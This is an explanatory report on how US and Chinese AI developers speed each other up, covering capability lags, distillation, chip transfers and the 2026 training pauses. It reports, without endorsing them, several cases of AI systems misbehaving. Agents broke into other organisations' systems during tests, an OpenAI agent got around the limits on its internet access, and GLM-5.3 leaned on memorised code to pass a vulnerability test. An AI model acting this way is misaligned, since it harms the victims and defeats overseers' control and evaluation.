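# Competitive acceleration among AI developers in different countries, and technology transfer through third parties

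## What does it mean for AI developers in different countries to speed each other up?

Competitive acceleration happens when one AI developer's progress causes a rival to work faster. The main rivals are companies in the United States and China. They train most of the leading general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A Chinese firm's advance can give an American firm a reason to hurry, and a Chinese firm can learn what is worth building from an American advance. Developers also get chips, computing power and know-how through third parties, which are other firms, people or states that supply one of the rivals or pass technology on.

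### How developers make a model, and what can cross a border

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge. In post-training, developers prepare it for use by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement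 learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, particularly from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models need more compute (processing power) both in training and in use. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

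That shift changes which training inputs the two countries share. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, so Qian concludes that labs in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. But developers have to make or buy post-training data, and China's industry for producing it is much younger.

Five things can move from one developer to another:

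- **Chips** are physical goods, and governments can require a licence to export them. A developer can also leave them where they are and use them over a network, which is known as remote access.
- **Weights** are a file. Whoever holds the file can run the model and modify it. Some developers publish theirs (an open-weight model), while others keep them and sell access.
- **Outputs** are the answers a model gives. Training a second model on them is called distillation. It is cheap: some researchers have improved a model markedly with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But it needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.
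- **People** carry know-how that nobody has written down.
- **Papers** carry methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, in 2017, and every developer since has had it for nothing.

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what open models provide because, as Edelman adds, many come without their training data. A rival then gets a finished product that it can run and alter, but only part of the recipe.

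### The developers and their suppliers

The American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI began as AI model developers. Google started in search and Meta in social media before they developed models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies competing at the very front.

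China has dozens of firms with competitive models, and their origins are more mixed. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, like Zhipu, has been publicly traded since January 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a large model in June 2026 and, according to Gul, trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

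Huawei has its own models but matters more as a supplier of AI chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese-made chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei made about half of those sales (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Before 2023, the American chip designer Nvidia alone had 90% or more of the market.

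Chinese and American developers also differ in how much they spend and how they release their models. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan reported, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, while most of the top American models are closed. Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer.

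All of these developers rely on hardware suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the sought-after chips, and TSMC, a chip manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Companies such as Super Micro Computer build the chips into servers, which cloud firms rent out by the hour. Several countries matter mainly because this equipment is traded or housed there. Singapore is a trading hub, Malaysia hosts data centres, and the Gulf states are wealthy buyers with ample energy. Thailand became part of the dispute in 2026, when a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely from there. China's government has objected to the allegation and Moonshot has not responded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

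### Four explanations for the pace

AI developers in different countries speed each other up when each moves faster than it would have if the other had stood still. Moving faster can mean increasing spending, releasing models sooner or improving their capabilities more quickly, and evidence of one does not establish the others. For example, a firm can launch a finished model early without having learned to build better ones.

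Competitive acceleration has two parts. One is the incentive effect, in which a developer or government invests more or releases sooner because it believes, correctly or not, that a rival has advanced or may do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a defined threshold, fear of losing the lead can keep American developers from slowing down, whatever Chinese labs are doing.

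Spillover is knowledge or capability that one developer produces and another gains without bearing its full cost. Buying or renting chips at the market price is ordinary trade and falls outside this definition, though a firm's supply of chips limits how quickly it can use what it learns.

The two effects can run in opposite directions, with the follower learning from the leader and the leader worrying about the follower. But the leader can also learn from the follower. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama, and that Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

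Another possible explanation, which needs no influence across the border, is parallel progress. Both sides advance because they read the same papers, train on the same web and have noticed that more compute gives better models. This explains why they move in the same direction, but it is less able to explain why the gap between them is so small, since Chinese labs have had far less compute and still trail by only months. Chan attributes this to a likely mixture of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and other factors, only some of which count as parallel progress. Whether an idea counts as a spillover also depends on when it is assessed. The transformer was a spillover in 2017 and is now common knowledge.

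The remaining explanation is domestic rivalry. Gul says Chinese companies compete as ferociously with one another as with foreign firms. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reports that more than ten Chinese labs are competing on price and for investors, and cites an analyst who expects some of them to disappear. American labs also compete with one another. But the same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are cutting prices to reduce the cost advantage of Chinese models, which is a response to foreign competitors, though only on price.

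In their pure forms, the four explanations lead to different predictions about how a developer would respond to three events.

| Explanation | A foreign rival stalls | Knowledge stops crossing the border | Rivals at home drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive effect | Eases off | Little change | Little change |
| Spillover | Catches up, then slows | Slows | Little change |
| Parallel progress | Little change | Little change | Little change |
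| Rivalry at home | Little change | Little change | Eases off |

Nobody can run these experiments, but pauses, blocked accounts and mergers come close. Cuts in chip supply are a poor substitute, because losing chips slows a developer under all four explanations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu pushed back its releases in late 2026 after its access to rented processors shrank. If so, Zhipu depends on rented chips, but we can't tell from the delay whether American progress had been driving the company.

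Timing and traces help too. If a firm raises its budget within days of a rival's launch, before its engineers could have learned anything, that points to incentive. Spillover sometimes leaves marks in the product: DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly given its name as ChatGPT, which Arbel and Tokson take as a sign of distillation. (The web was by then full of ChatGPT's answers, so ordinary pre-training could have had some of the same effect.)

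The hardest cases are those in which several kinds of influence may be present at once. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, four months later. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, so Arbel and Tokson think the decisive information was that the approach worked. That is best classed as spillover, since it would have spared DeepSeek an expensive gamble even if DeepSeek had not wanted to compete. But researchers had long speculated that letting models compute for longer would improve their results, and DeepSeek may already have been working on this. It may also have hurried because of o1, or because of Alibaba and Moonshot. The four-month gap is compatible with all of these explanations. DeepSeek's own records would settle more than the release dates can, because they could show when the work on reasoning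 began and whether people and chips moved to it after September 2024.

### Is there a race, and towards what?

American officials freely describe AI development as a race. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, opens by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, record that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both linked a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI first.

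The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that the Trump administration now prefers to call AI "superintelligence". Researchers use that word for systems far beyond human ability, so an official claim to lead in superintelligence may refer only to today's AI.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers instead want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, one that raises output across manufacturing, health care, research and government as computers did. In the Brookings discussion, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan fit his account because they concern adoption. OhmyNews' *America Puts AI on Trial, China Sends It to Work* gives them as 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90% by 2030.

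Chinese companies are a partial exception. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Zhipu does too. Its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years concentrating on long tasks, autonomous groups of agents, models that train themselves, and safety. *The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move “three mountains”* (Zimubang, 2026) presents this plan as a route to AGI. That interpretation comes from a commentary outlet, but Zhipu had just raised HK$31.4 billion in new shares, to spend by the end of 2027. The Chinese state is in a great hurry to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, an effort Chan also likens to the Manhattan Project.

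Critics object to the word "race" for different reasons. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, so a lead brings only temporary rewards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that a race to superintelligence could happen, but judge that China does not yet appear intent on one. According to an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction, many of its promoters stand to profit from it, and the real race to AGI is among mostly American firms.

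Edelman nearly reverses that last view. He agrees that "race" is too simple, but thinks the idea is more deeply rooted in China's politics and economics, while in the United States it serves more to justify policies after the fact. Part of this disagreement is probably about which contest is meant, since China can be racing for industrial self-reliance without racing for AGI. Statements of intent are weak evidence either way, because American labs gain from talk of a Chinese threat and Beijing gains from playing it down.

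AI developers in different countries can speed each other up even when they have different goals. An American lab can hurry because it fears a Chinese programme that has other aims, and a Chinese firm that wants cheap factory software can still learn from an American model built to pursue AGI. If Chan is right about Beijing, the incentive effect on the Chinese government should be weaker at the frontier than in chips and adoption, but the spillovers to Chinese firms would be just as large.

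## How far apart are developers in different countries?

In 2026, most evaluators put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The figure depends on which skills an evaluator tests, which models it compares and how it counts the months. On a few tests, Chinese models have matched or beaten American ones.

### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the release of the first leading model to score at least as high as the follower's new model and the release of that new model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag with the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined score on hard tests. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag doesn't show how long Zhipu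 will take to reach that score.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the gap between China and the United States, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on each day and counts back to the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four. In December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

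Averaging the lag over every day gives a higher figure than measuring it only on release days, because the lag keeps growing until the follower releases something new. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model from four months earlier. The lag grows from four months on release day to almost ten on the day before the next release, so measuring on release days gives four months and averaging over every day gives seven.

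### The estimates so far

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. By 2026 this had become a reasonable substitute for the gap between countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The two gaps aren't identical, since Meta and OpenAI have also published weights and some Chinese models are closed.

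CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones across several subjects. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 most closely matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises CAISI's April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cyber tests of the same two Chinese models. Epoch AI's more specialised comparisons, listed in *Open-weight models*, include a test of whether models can follow photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture.

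| Evaluator | Date | Models compared | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight with closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese with American | General | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight with closed | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American | General | 6 |
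| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight with closed | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed | Cyber | 6–7 |

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI's range was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has since narrowed, but Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models grew slightly.

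The gap probably widened again in late November, when Tom's Hardware reported Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The difference was 18 points, up from 9 between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since June, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. The change probably also explains why the top Chinese score in November was lower than GLM-5.2's in June. Some of the extra nine points must come from the new tests, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the published scores.

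### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. An October Bloomberg Businessweek article, published in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), claimed that K3 had practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. For the article, Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. K3 built the site for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. But most of the seven sites worked perfectly, so the test is better evidence about price than about which model is most capable.

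Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had tested K3 on much harder work in July. One test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models scored significantly higher. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

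The institutes also set up a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 11 but well short of the top American models at 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

These results cover only cyber skills, and the institutes couldn't run their full set of tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3 may have been much closer in other areas. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that K3 and GLM-5.3 can both do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. The Businessweek claim is therefore believable for everyday coding in July 2026, but wrong for the hardest security work.

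GLM-5.2 had a similar reception a month earlier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for a model that could match Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). CAISI's broader tests then placed it six months behind.

### Why the measures disagree

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These percentages don't measure the gap in time. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4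 scores only 16% below GPT-5, although OpenAI released them 29 months apart.

A gap in ECI points can be converted into months if the frontier advances at a steady pace. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals five points, and Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 gives nearly the same result. But when Epoch measured the open-weight gap in both units, it found an average of four months and eight points, and eight points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

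The likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. Alibaba's best model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, scored about 145, and the first American model to pass that level was o3, at nearly 147. Counting from o3's release therefore treats Alibaba's score as about one and a half points higher than it was. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, which is wider than the gap between the countries.

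Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or by accident. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Distillation could also inflate scores if it passes on a stronger model's answers without the underlying ability. But Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorized code too, so correcting for memorization wouldn't necessarily widen the gap.

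A Chinese model scored highest in one test that ruled out memorisation. The Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, which no model could have seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other American models found fewer. This is good evidence that Chinese models' cyber skills don't come only from memorisation. It's weaker evidence that they lead, because A Security ran every model inside its own product and included none from Anthropic. It also tested commercial American models, whose safeguards may have made them refuse some of the work. UK AISI and CAISI switched those safeguards off, which may partly explain why their results differ from A Security's.

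ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that relying on release dates leads Epoch to understate the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. Chinese labs do sometimes wait. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra two months should be included when comparing who has the strongest AI, since unreleased models count, but not when measuring how quickly Chinese firms copy American products, since there is little to copy before public release.

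### What a steady lag cannot show

A steady lag means that two groups are moving at the same speed, but it doesn't show that one causes the other's speed. Spillover, parallel progress and equal growth in spending could each produce a steady lag.

Epoch's scores rule out the possibility that Chinese labs advance at a fixed pace of their own. The American frontier rose by only about four points between March 2023 and June 2024, then by 20 in the next 14 months. Chinese models also gained almost 20 points in the 14 months after first passing GPT-4. Both groups sped up at nearly the same time, but labs in both countries also began training reasoning models in this period. According to Epoch, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since those models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This shared method could have produced the whole pattern, though that leaves open how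 Chinese labs learned it.

The size of the lag may be more informative than its steadiness. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is roughly half that. One of Chan's explanations for the smaller gap was efficient engineering, but ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing because labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find more of the improvements. The 13-month figure also assumes that past relationships between compute and capability still hold, which may not be true for newer training methods.

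### Do followers gain fastest on the newest skills?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese labs catch up fastest on skills that American labs have just released, as would be expected if they learn mainly from American models. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully match that model on that author's tests. ChinaTalk argues that China is now closest in agentic coding, where its labs also appear to have drawn most on American models.

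Cyber skills improved quickly too. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and said that every gain came from post-training on the same base model (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed security officials earlier in the year, managed 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was using the result to warn about open weights, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

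This pattern could also arise without copying, because computers can automatically check answers to coding and hacking tasks, which makes those tasks well suited to reinforcement learning in any country. Epoch's figures also don't fit the copying prediction very well. Open-weight models were about as far behind on cyber skills, which every leading lab was watching (6–7 months), as on furniture assembly, which few would have tried to copy (about 7 months).

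Skills that American labs have developed but not yet released would make a better test. If Chinese models improved on those as quickly as on skills already in public use, their improvement couldn't be coming from American products.

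## Do developers hurry when a foreign rival advances, and slow down when it pauses?

American developers have changed their prices, their terms of access and some launch plans after Chinese advances. There is much less evidence that these advances have made them build better models sooner. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, Chinese developers seem to have carried on as before. Only a handful of events bear on either question, and the best known is weaker evidence than it first appears.

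### January 2025, day by day

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding tests, and DeepSeek gave the weights away. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. That evening Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI launched the reasoning model o3-mini.

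A month before R1 came out, OpenAI had already promised o3-mini for about the end of January, so the release of o3-mini after R1 doesn't show that R1 made OpenAI hurry.

| Date | Event | Did the plan predate R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and o3-mini | Yes |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says o3-mini is finished and about two weeks from launch | Yes |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot releases its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5 | Yes |
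| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | Almost certainly |
| 22 January | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, releases Doubao 1.5 Pro | Almost certainly |
| 23 January | Altman says ChatGPT's free users will get o3-mini | Unknown |
| 24 January | Meta announces capital spending of up to $65 billion for 2025 | Probably |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall, and Altman promises earlier releases | No |
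| 29 January | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the new year holiday | The model, yes; the date, unknown |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Yes |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources | The tool, yes; the date, unknown |
| 6 February | OpenAI begins to show more of o3-mini's reasoning | Probably not |

OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule. The full o3 model, which Altman had said would follow shortly, didn't arrive until April. If OpenAI brought any release forward, it was most likely deep research, but the company has never said when it originally planned to launch it.

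R1 probably did change what OpenAI gave away. Before R1, free users of ChatGPT had never had a reasoning model, and OpenAI had hidden its models' raw reasoning, partly so that competitors couldn't copy it. R1 was free and showed its reasoning in full. Within 17 days, OpenAI had given free users some access to a reasoning model and was showing more of its models' reasoning. Altman also said on 31 January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and that August it published its first open-weight language models since 2019. These changes affected how OpenAI sold and shared its work, but they have little bearing on how fast it could improve its models.

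The effect on spending is harder to judge. Investors sold Nvidia's shares because a cheap, capable model suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. Yet in early February Alphabet, Google's parent, announced $75 billion of capital spending for the year, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. The timing is weak evidence for the incentive effect, because companies may have set their budgets well before announcing them. These firms plan data centres many months ahead, their spending had been climbing for two years, and Microsoft had already published its $80 billion plan on 3 January.

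The rush of Chinese releases has a similar problem. Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, so it wasn't responding to R1, and ByteDance released its model two days later, which was too soon to have trained it in response. Alibaba may well have timed Qwen2.5-Max to answer a competitor, since few Chinese companies launch products on the first day of the Lunar New Year. But it compared the model with V3 from DeepSeek, which is also based in Hangzhou, so the competitor was probably domestic. The holiday is also a customary deadline. Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models in the weeks before the 2026 holiday, when there was no release like R1 to respond to.

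### Do rivals at home matter more?

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many public tests. About two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents and on a personal assistant called Pulse, and moved people onto improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

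GPT-5.2 was also in development before the shock. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had worked on it for many months, and that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for the release date. Even so, the evidence of an incentive effect is stronger here than in January 2025, because OpenAI moved staff and gave up other projects, which it didn't have to do to promise earlier releases after R1.

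The two shocks differed in size as well as country of origin, so I don't think the comparison is enough to conclude that OpenAI cares more about Google than about China.

R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had already surpassed with o3. But Gemini 3 overtook the best model OpenAI was selling, and Google could offer it to billions of search users. A fair test would need a Chinese model that overtook OpenAI as clearly as Gemini 3 did, and none has. For now, the most cautious interpretation is that OpenAI reacts to any company that threatens to take its customers, and that its strongest competitors so far have been American.

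### China as an argument

In 2017, long before any Chinese lab was close, Altman told American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. He argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells the episode, which the New Yorker first reported. The article draws on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues trace how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and changes to chip policy.

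Military suppliers cited competition with China when asking for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China to justify measures ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the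 word "China" to anything could get it done.

It's harder to show that the argument changed any decision. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 proved that President Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and he did so on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model made the decision easier to defend but can't have caused it.

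Both sides of the debate over chip exports also invoke competition with China. Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia and David Sacks cite it as a reason to allow them, so that the world builds on American technology. Since the same premise is used to support opposite policies, other interests must also influence which policy each side favors. But the Biden administration's controls of October 2022 do look like a real effect of rivalry, because officials designed them to hold China back and would have had no reason to adopt them otherwise.

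Military policy may be another real case. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. They worry that talk of a race can start one, since each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. There is a little evidence that this talk affects China. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained to Samm Sacks that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

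Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. This is a clear incentive effect, because a rival's progress now determines whether Anthropic pauses. However, the competitor doesn't have to be Chinese, and Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google. It is also impossible to know whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge under pressure.

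### Did anyone slow down when American labs paused?

The American pauses of 2026 came after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access.

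Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace at home on 12 September, and Altman and Musk supported him. He also wanted tighter limits on China's access to chips, action against distillation and better protection of model weights. According to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026), he believed these measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

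Chinese engineers objected mostly on grounds of fairness. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote that people still building their careers can't wait out a pause the way people who already have resources can. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why American companies always got to set the game and then change its rules. A DeepSeek engineer said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month around this time, according to the same article. In December, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese experts still wanted innovation to continue alongside safety work.

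No Chinese developer has publicly said that it slowed down because American developers did. Zhipu did delay some releases late in the year, but Tom's Hardware attributed the delays to a shortage of rented processors.

If fear of American progress drives Chinese labs, they should have eased off during the pauses. They didn't, which counts slightly against the incentive effect. The evidence is weak because the pauses lasted only weeks and covered only some kinds of training, and both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, emphasized these releases and complained that the companies were still accelerating in computing power and new models. A lab that is four to eight months behind also still has a lot of catching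 up to do when the leader stops for two weeks. The models that Chinese labs released in September were already in training before the pauses began.

The 16 releases are weak evidence that Chinese labs sped up, too. If they had fallen at random across a month, there would still be about a 98% chance that at least one came within a week after any given American announcement and looked like a response to it.

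Financial economists deal with this problem through event studies, which compare what happened after a surprise with what they would have expected without it. They have daily share prices and thousands of past surprises to work with. The record for AI developers contains only one well-dated foreign shock (R1), one well-dated domestic shock (Gemini 3) and a cluster of overlapping pauses in a single summer. A useful study would need dozens of events, including domestic and foreign advances of similar size, and above all the labs' release schedules and allocations of staff and chips from before each event. We can tell that o3-mini wasn't a response to R1 only because of Altman's post of 17 January 2025, and labs rarely publish their plans so precisely.

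### What Washington and Beijing did

Neither government backed a slowdown. On 13 September, Trump played down calls for him to intervene and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Two days later, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, according to a Reuters report cited in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

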